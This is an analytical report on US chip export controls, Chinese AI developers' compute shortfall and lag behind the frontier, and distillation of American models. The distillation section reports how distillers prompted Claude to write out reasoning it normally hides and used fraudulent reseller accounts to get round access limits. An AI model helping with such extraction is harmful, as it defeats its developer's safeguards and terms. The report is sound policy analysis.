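A developer needs computing power to run experiments, train its next model and serve customers. Most of an AI laboratory's spending on computing power goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). All three uses draw on the same chips, so a company with many customers may have to choose between serving them and working on its next model.

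A training run that took the leader three months would take two and a half years on a tenth as many of the same chips, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. In practice, a developer with few chips trains a smaller model or waits until it has more chips or better methods. It also tests fewer ideas.

Export controls take time to have this effect because chips already sold keep working for years. Their owners fall behind only as competitors add newer and faster chips.

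### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Training needs both because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. The aim was to cut off the whole Chinese AI industry, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Controls on the military alone would not have worked because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties its companies closely to its armed forces.

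Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. The US government said they gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two misjudgements in the 2022 rule. First, developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, even if this was inefficient. Second, link speed was a poor test, because a manufacturer could understate it or sell chips that let the buyer adjust it later.

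According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, the government removed link speed from the test in October 2023. This change brought the A800 and H800 under control. From 17 November 2023 suppliers also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies operated. In December 2024 the government added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

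The rules became less clear in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some suppliers may have concluded that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries no longer needed licences, and Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without them. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

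Until January 2026, the United States presumed it would refuse licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. A new rule from BIS (2026) loosened this policy to a case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers must also check who uses the chips, to prevent blacklisted companies from using them remotely.

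The H200 rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses the same unit for overseas data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one if they share work and resources as a single system. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later uses for Chinese customers.

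Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, which is typical for training, those chips would need five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train DeepSeek's R1. Matching the total for GPT-4 would take more than two years. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power under the limit for experiments or a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model. It could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but that would suit experiments, which can run separately, much better than one large training run.

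Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned customers in those countries are exempt.

### What Congress was weighing in December 2026

Support for tighter controls grew in November after US authorities came to suspect a businesswoman linked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of spying for China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) counted at least four chip-export bills. By early December leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would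 do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access to chips in overseas data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

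Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed to be included in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it could still have removed the chip measures. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%.

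The ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because Nvidia is not openly selling even the older H200 in China. It would mainly prevent the administration from reversing its policy, as it did on the H200. The MATCH Act could matter more in the long run, because it is the only one of the three measures that would affect how many chips China can make.

### Four routes to computing power

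Chinese developers still buy some American chips legally. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there and has told investors not to expect revenue from China. At $2.4 billion a quarter, sales would come to about $10 billion a year, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the frontier. Nash (*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026) mentions documents showing that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, but those chips add no computing power until Nvidia delivers them.

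Chips bought in earlier years also add to Chinese developers' computing power. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence until the 2023 update. Its V4 Pro, from April 2026, used Chinese chips only to run the finished model, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*. That suggests DeepSeek still trained it on foreign chips, most likely Nvidia's. Such stockpiles become less useful every year as frontier training runs grow.

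Smuggling is the hardest route to measure because nobody publishes the sales. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but gave no quantity. Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether chips were illegally rerouted, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies. Nvidia plans to require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track its processors. None of this shows which Chinese developers use smuggled chips, or how many.

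Renting chips became important because it was legal. For nearly twenty years the US government did not treat cloud computing as an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains, so a Chinese company could use chips abroad that it could not import. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, an early example, rented Nvidia A100s through third parties after the first controls, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as a path of least resistance.

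Alibaba and Moonshot are among the developers that have relied on overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects serious delays if it loses access. The newspaper also cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Neither report gives the number of chips. The new rule therefore affects at least two of the five Chinese developers for which there is good evidence of being near the frontier, including the one with the best model.

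China's own chips are the only source of computing power that American rules on chip sales cannot cut off directly. The best known is Huawei's Ascend. Huawei and Enflame have gained market share through supply deals with AI developers, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are trying to depend less on American chips for training, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascend. The largest known example of training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan.

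### LongCat 2.0

Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 30 June 2026. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes it as the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) using a cluster of more than 50,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

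The type and number of chips are both uncertain. xyzlabs points out in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that Meituan's official material doesn't name the chip or give a total. Other outlets attribute the figure of 50,000 to Meituan itself, and some Chinese reports go up to 60,000. Many people infer from technical clues, such as the amount of memory, that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, but neither company has confirmed this.

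A training run on a large cluster is not necessarily large. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 35 trillion tokens, LongCat would need 100 billion active parameters to match GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if all 1.6 trillion of its parameters were active, which would be very unusual for a model this big, the total would be 3.4 × 10²⁶, still below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. LongCat's first stage of training therefore took fewer operations, and probably many times fewer, than the whole of Grok 4's training, which xAI had completed a year earlier.

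LongCat's results are good for a model made this way. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On that test, it had caught up with an American model released two months earlier. Chinese models usually do best on public coding tests, so the result doesn't show that LongCat was only two months behind in general.

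Meituan's training of LongCat showed that Chinese chips are reliable enough, and their software mature enough, for a training run of this size. The remaining questions are how many such chips China can make, and how much slower and more expensive they are to use. If the leaders' training runs grow fourfold a year, a company with 50,000 chips would need 200,000 a year later, and 800,000 the year after that, to keep pace. Better chips would reduce those numbers, but the MATCH Act would restrict the factory capacity to make them.

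### The shortfall in months

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

To convert such a ratio to time, we need effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *G* every year, and a follower now has 1/*R* of it. The leader was at the follower's present level *y* years ago, where *G*^*y* = *R*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

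*y* = ln *R* / ln *G*

A reasonable value for *G* is 12, the product of two long-run trends from Epoch AI's earlier work. Each year, the computing power of frontier training runs grew about fourfold, and better methods made each unit of computing power about three times as productive. With *R* = 10, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 2.48 years, or about 11 months. The table shows how the lag changes if growth is slower or faster.

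| Leader's advantage in effective compute (*R*) | Lag if *G* = 8 | Lag if *G* = 12 | Lag if *G* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 20 times | 17 months | 14 months | 13 months |

Reasonable changes in *G* alter the result by only a few months. The larger uncertainty is in *R*. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, because companies pay different prices for chips and electricity, and some of Anthropic's spending went on serving its many customers. National totals give a much lower ratio. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts 74% of the world's computing power in the United States. If China had all of the remaining 26%, the ratio would be 2.8 and the lag about five months. China has less than that, and about a dozen developers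 share it. But the national totals leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

For a tenfold shortfall in computing power, the formula gives a lag five to eight months longer than the three to six months measured for the best Chinese model. Moonshot may have more computing power than MiniMax or Z.ai, which would explain part of the difference. But the formula gives a lag of more than 14 months for one of those two companies, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind when it came out and MiniMax's M3 was perhaps six to nine months behind.

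DeepSeek's R1 shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times its estimate for R1. By the formula, R1 should have appeared 11 months after o1. It came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

The formula can also be used to estimate the computing ratio from the lag. With *G* at 12, a six-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 3.5. A developer that is six months behind with a tenth of the leader's computing power must be getting almost three times as much out of each unit. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on the leaders' outputs (distillation) could shrink a tenfold gap several-fold, which would be enough to account for this difference. It doubts that distillation and copied methods together could make up for the whole tenfold shortage.

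### Signs that the controls slow Chinese developers

In the first years of the controls, Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total computing power had hardly changed. That would explain why the lag didn't grow. The constant lag could mean either that the controls achieved nothing or that they kept China from catching up.

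There are two reasons to expect a stronger effect from now on. First, American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and Chinese companies cannot buy the chips to match them. Second, the November rule restricts the route that had made up for this shortage. If the leaders' computing power grows fourfold a year and a follower's grows twofold, the ratio between them, *R*, doubles every year. With *G* at 12, each doubling adds about 3.3 months to the lag.

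People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Longer gaps would increase both its average and its maximum lag behind the frontier.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights. If each major release came equally close and nothing appeared in between, Moonshot would be five months behind on average with six months between releases, and eight months behind just before the next one. With twelve months between releases, those figures would rise to eight and fourteen months. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro, which came out about three months after K3, would reduce them. A shortage of computing power that also made each new model weaker would increase them.

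The forecast may be too pessimistic. The sources are anonymous, and they describe a complete loss of access, while the rule allows licences and doesn't restrict smaller amounts of computing power. Still, Moonshot had little reason to exaggerate in its internal planning, so the forecast is harder to dismiss as lobbying than a public complaint about the rule or a public boast that it made no difference.

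Early signs from the rental market suggest the same. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% from its end-of-October level, to $7.19. If Chinese companies had found an easy way around the rule, the data centres would have less need for new customers. The price drop is weaker evidence, because new supply could also have contributed to it.

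Z.ai's next flagship is also late, but chips alone do not explain the delay, which is partly due to obstacles to distillation. Before the new rule, its chief executive, Tang Jie, had suggested that the gap with the United States might actually be widening, as Epoch AI noted in April.

### The case that controls made Chinese developers stronger

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese developers learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group gave Osmonbekov the example of attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to all the others. Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the length. Chinese developers found methods that reduce the complexity of these calculations about tenfold by concentrating on the most relevant pieces.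 Burke thinks they looked for such methods because they couldn't simply add more chips, as American developers did at first.

Epoch AI sees some truth in the argument that a company with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing power, because a failed experiment is much more expensive at the leaders' scale. But an efficient method narrows the gap only while the leaders do not use it. DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, and American developers can apply them to ten times as many chips. If both sides save the same proportion of computing power, the Americans keep their tenfold advantage. A tenfold saving on attention also reduces the computing power for the whole training run by much less than tenfold, because attention is only part of the calculation.

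A shortage of computing power also makes it harder to find better methods. A developer has to test whether an idea that works on a small model still works on a large one, and those tests use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI points out that modern language models and reasoning models were developed by OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of computing power. It expects that developers with more chips will, if anything, find improvements faster.

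The argument about China's chip industry is stronger. Controls on Nvidia gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought better American products. Those customers bring in money and find and fix software faults, which is hard to do without large real projects like LongCat. China had also made technical progress that US officials did not anticipate in the early rules. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to stop Chinese manufacturing at about 14 nanometres.

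China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Export controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, but controls on manufacturing equipment limit how many Chinese companies can make. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese production may catch up. Controls could therefore lengthen the lag until the end of the decade and shorten it afterwards. The early effect matters more if dangerous AI systems arrive within three years, and the later one if they take fifteen.

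### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be if the controls had never existed. But the November rule affects some developers much more than others, so comparing them should help estimate that gap.

| What to watch in 2027 | If controls lengthen the lag | If controls mainly strengthened Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Time between major releases at Moonshot and Alibaba, which have used chips abroad | It grows, while Meituan's does not | It changes little |
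| DeepSeek V5, if trained on Ascend chips as planned | Late, or further behind the frontier than V4 Pro was | On time, and closer to the frontier |
| Total computing power of the AI chips China makes | Grows less than fourfold a year | Grows fourfold a year or more |
| New methods that save computing power | American developers soon benefit equally | Chinese developers keep an advantage with the same number of chips |

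American companies' efforts to stop distillation complicate the comparison because they began to have an effect at about the same time. If Z.ai slows down, outsiders may be unable to tell how much of the delay comes from a shortage of chips. ByteDance could be a useful check, since it has reportedly refused to distil. A longer lag there would be easier to attribute to a shortage of computing power, if an independent tester measured ByteDance's models regularly.

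Moonshot's release dates should give the first clear result, though perhaps not with its next model. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so at its usual six-month interval the next major release would come in January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences. Moonshot could train that model mostly on computing power it already rents. The following release would come in July 2027 on the old schedule, or in January 2028 or later if the internal forecast is right.

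## How followers catch up with less computing power

If a follower is six months behind with a tenth of the leader's computing power, it is getting almost three times as much from each unit. Epoch AI describes three ways to do this. The follower can train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), copy the leader's methods, or find better methods of its own. Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation.

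### Distillation step by step

In the strict sense, distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that another model (the teacher) gives to every possible next piece of text. Customers of closed American models usually see only the finished text, so Chinese developers train on that instead. People now call both practices distillation.

The developer starts by writing queries in areas where the teacher is stronger, such as programming or the use of software tools. It wants the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, but many leading models show users only a summary of that reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one way around this, in which DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step.

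Next the developer selects which answers to keep. It can check a mathematical answer against a known result and run code to see if it works. Other answers need a score from a person or a model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

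The student then trains on the selected examples, which adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answers more likely. This takes little text. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. Meituan used nearly 9,000 times as many tokens in the first stage of training LongCat 2.0. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

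The stronger model can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and further training, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This is most useful for tasks like writing a report, where no program can check the result. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude this way, and scaling01 counts the practice as distillation even though the student never copies the teacher's text.

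### An experiment in Shanghai, 2024

An early example, involving models that are now all at least two years old, shows how few answers a developer may need. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University set out to reproduce it. They first tried to build a similar training method themselves, one that searched through many possible lines of reasoning. In November they tried distillation.

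According to AsiaOne, the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, identifies the source of the answers as o1-mini, a smaller version. That model showed only a summary of its reasoning, so the researchers prompted it to expand the summary.

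The resulting model beat o1-preview on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, according to *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that o1-mini also beats o1-preview on AIME, so the new model may only have approached, not surpassed, the level of the model it learned from.

Ten thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on a huge amount of text, and the examples probably taught it mainly to work through problems at greater length. The researchers called the result a "bitter lesson" and warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

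### What carries over and what does not

How much a student model gains from distillation depends partly on its size. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Epoch AI compares their results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and the broader MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
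| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME, which is harder. Size limits Chinese flagship models less, because they have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters.

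How much a student model learns also depends on whether the teacher's output includes its reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B, scored under 1% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on questions and final answers raised the score to 3%, while training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. Reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the student scored 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on reasoning. The starting score below 1% on GSM8K also suggests that the model rarely answered in the format the test required, so part of the large gain may come from learning the format.

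Student models that are already well trained may gain nothing from distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters before and after distillation on five mathematics benchmarks. In most of the combinations tested, the models got worse. The students had already had extra training in following instructions, and the distillation data was a fixed public collection. The result therefore doesn't rule out gains from data that a developer chooses to suit its own model, but it suggests that the choice of data matters more than the amount.

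Procedures transfer best from stronger models to weaker ones. *D-Skill* (2026) describes a method that compares how a stronger and a weaker model handle the same tasks and writes the differences as instructions for the weaker one. This closed 75% to 95% of the gap on spreadsheet work, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles without changing the weaker model's weights. The method improved planning, checking and tool use, but it could not provide deeper calculation or perception, or make up for a model that was too small.

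It is also hard to distil an ability that the teacher model refuses to show. This may be one reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 is good at programming but far behind American models at writing working attacks on software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests, and that its training data therefore contained little advanced hacking. The government testers, who had switched off those safeguards in the American models, did not draw this conclusion. The safeguards also don't block everything. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Z.ai of distilling the hacking abilities of leading American models.

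A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well over long tasks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that copied answers can't replace this training. The follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the computing power.

### Evidence of distillation on a large scale

In a review published in November 2026 and carried by AsiaOne, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Companies were writing software to automate it, and specialist workers were preparing the material. In one paper from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should share out programming problems, then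 trained a smaller model to do the planning.

Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. The papers that Reuters describes mostly concern small models trained on the outputs of models that were no longer the best available. They show that the practice is common, but reveal much less about how Chinese developers train their flagship models.

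American developers' disclosures bear more directly on that question. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, according to The News.

Later that month, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three companies. Epoch AI assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert suggested, to estimate how much text MiniMax obtained. The table uses the same assumption for all three companies.

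| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Rough amount of text | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion tokens | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion tokens | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion tokens | Coding and the use of tools |

Even DeepSeek's small total is more than a third of the text needed to distil R1. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with ordinary customers' requests.

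The US government made its own accusations in an April White House memo, which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, explained in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse the six companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

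Some of the agencies' details seem inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, so GPT-5 could have been used only for later versions of DeepSeek's models, and the dates may be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away.

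The agencies report more specifically that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. With a model that large, Moonshot had probably finished or nearly finished the first stage of training by the time Fable 5 came out, so the Fable data could have shaped only the last part.

### Main cause or one of several?

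American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the September accusations, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. It added that some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

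The two governments agree that distillation is a legitimate technique but disagree over whether these companies had the right to use it on these models. No law prohibits distillation, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. None of this shows how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress.

The American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than the official and call distillation the core of the companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large campaign shows only that the companies value the data. Anthropic says MiniMax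 took almost four times as much from Claude as Moonshot did, but MiniMax has the weaker model.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that distillation plays a large role. The six companies accused of it include all five Chinese developers for which there is good evidence that they are near the frontier. ByteDance, which is far richer than most of them, reportedly refused to distil and fell behind. And scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between about August and October 2025, around the time the agencies say several of the campaigns were under way.

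Each of these observations has another possible explanation. American agencies would naturally look hardest at the companies with the best models, and ByteDance is a single case. scaling01 doubts that the change of pace reliably shows when distillation began, and gives other reasons for the change. Following is easier than leading because the leader shows which direction to take. The index also measured visible skills that developers can train for directly, and looking only at the fastest-growing Chinese companies selects those whose gambles succeeded.

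The causes probably multiply, but the disagreement also rests on an assumption that they can be added up. To use invented figures, suppose a developer gets 1.5 times as much out of its chips through better engineering and twice as much through distillation, which together make the threefold gain that the lag implies. Losing the engineering would remove half of the extra output and losing distillation would remove three quarters, so the shares add up to more than the whole. Distillation also depends on engineering, because a company with poor engineering would have no model good enough to be worth training this way.

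The most direct evidence comes from Z.ai, which had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new limits on overseas computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.2, and a model that much larger could easily have run late anyway.

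The delay does fit Anthropic's announcement in October of early evidence that new defences had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful to them. But a 90% cut would still have left MiniMax with some 13 billion tokens, more than three times what distilling R1 required. A 99% cut would have left it with 1.3 billion. That difference could decide whether a campaign is still worth running.

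### Copying methods without copying models

The second route is to learn the leader's methods, which requires no access to its model. Leaders publish some methods, and followers work out others from product descriptions, conversations with other researchers and the knowledge that something works at all. In 2017, Google researchers published the attention mechanism at the centre of today's language models, and every developer in this report uses it.

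Epoch AI's best-documented example of inferring another developer's methods comes from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of proteins, and at first outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took half as much computing power to train.

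Similarly, several developers had reasoning models within months of o1, some of them trained with several times less computing power. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. If so, the hard part was knowing that the idea worked. *Scaling of Search and Learning* tries to reconstruct how OpenAI might have trained o1 and reviews several public imitations.

Copying methods helps followers less than distillation does. A developer that learns a method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Followers also still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on these than on final training runs. The leaders can copy followers' methods too, and researchers move in both directions, though the American companies pay better. Epoch AI estimates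 that salaries for junior researchers are around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### What the efficiency techniques save

Chinese developers have also found their own ways to save computing power, and their technical reports describe many of them in detail. DeepSeek's May 2024 report on its V2 model gives figures for two. V2 is a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek's previous large model had 67 billion parameters, all of them active. V2 therefore needs roughly a third as much arithmetic per token, but training on a trillion tokens still took 172,800 chip-hours, 42.5% less than the 300,600 needed before. Chip time fell less than arithmetic partly because the chips in a mixture of experts spend more time exchanging data.

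V2 also introduced multi-head latent attention. When a language model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. For long texts, this data fills much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses the data and expands it when needed. V2 needed 93% less memory for this data than the older model and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast, though other changes contributed to the speed. The method helps most when a model is generating text, including for customers and for the many practice attempts in reinforcement learning, but it does little for the first stage of training.

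DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also from 2024, makes the reinforcement learning itself cheaper. A common method trains a second network alongside the model to predict how well each attempt should score, because the training needs to know whether an attempt was better or worse than expected. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each score *r* with the others:

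advantage = (*r* − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely. Training no longer needs the second network, which is often about as large as the model.

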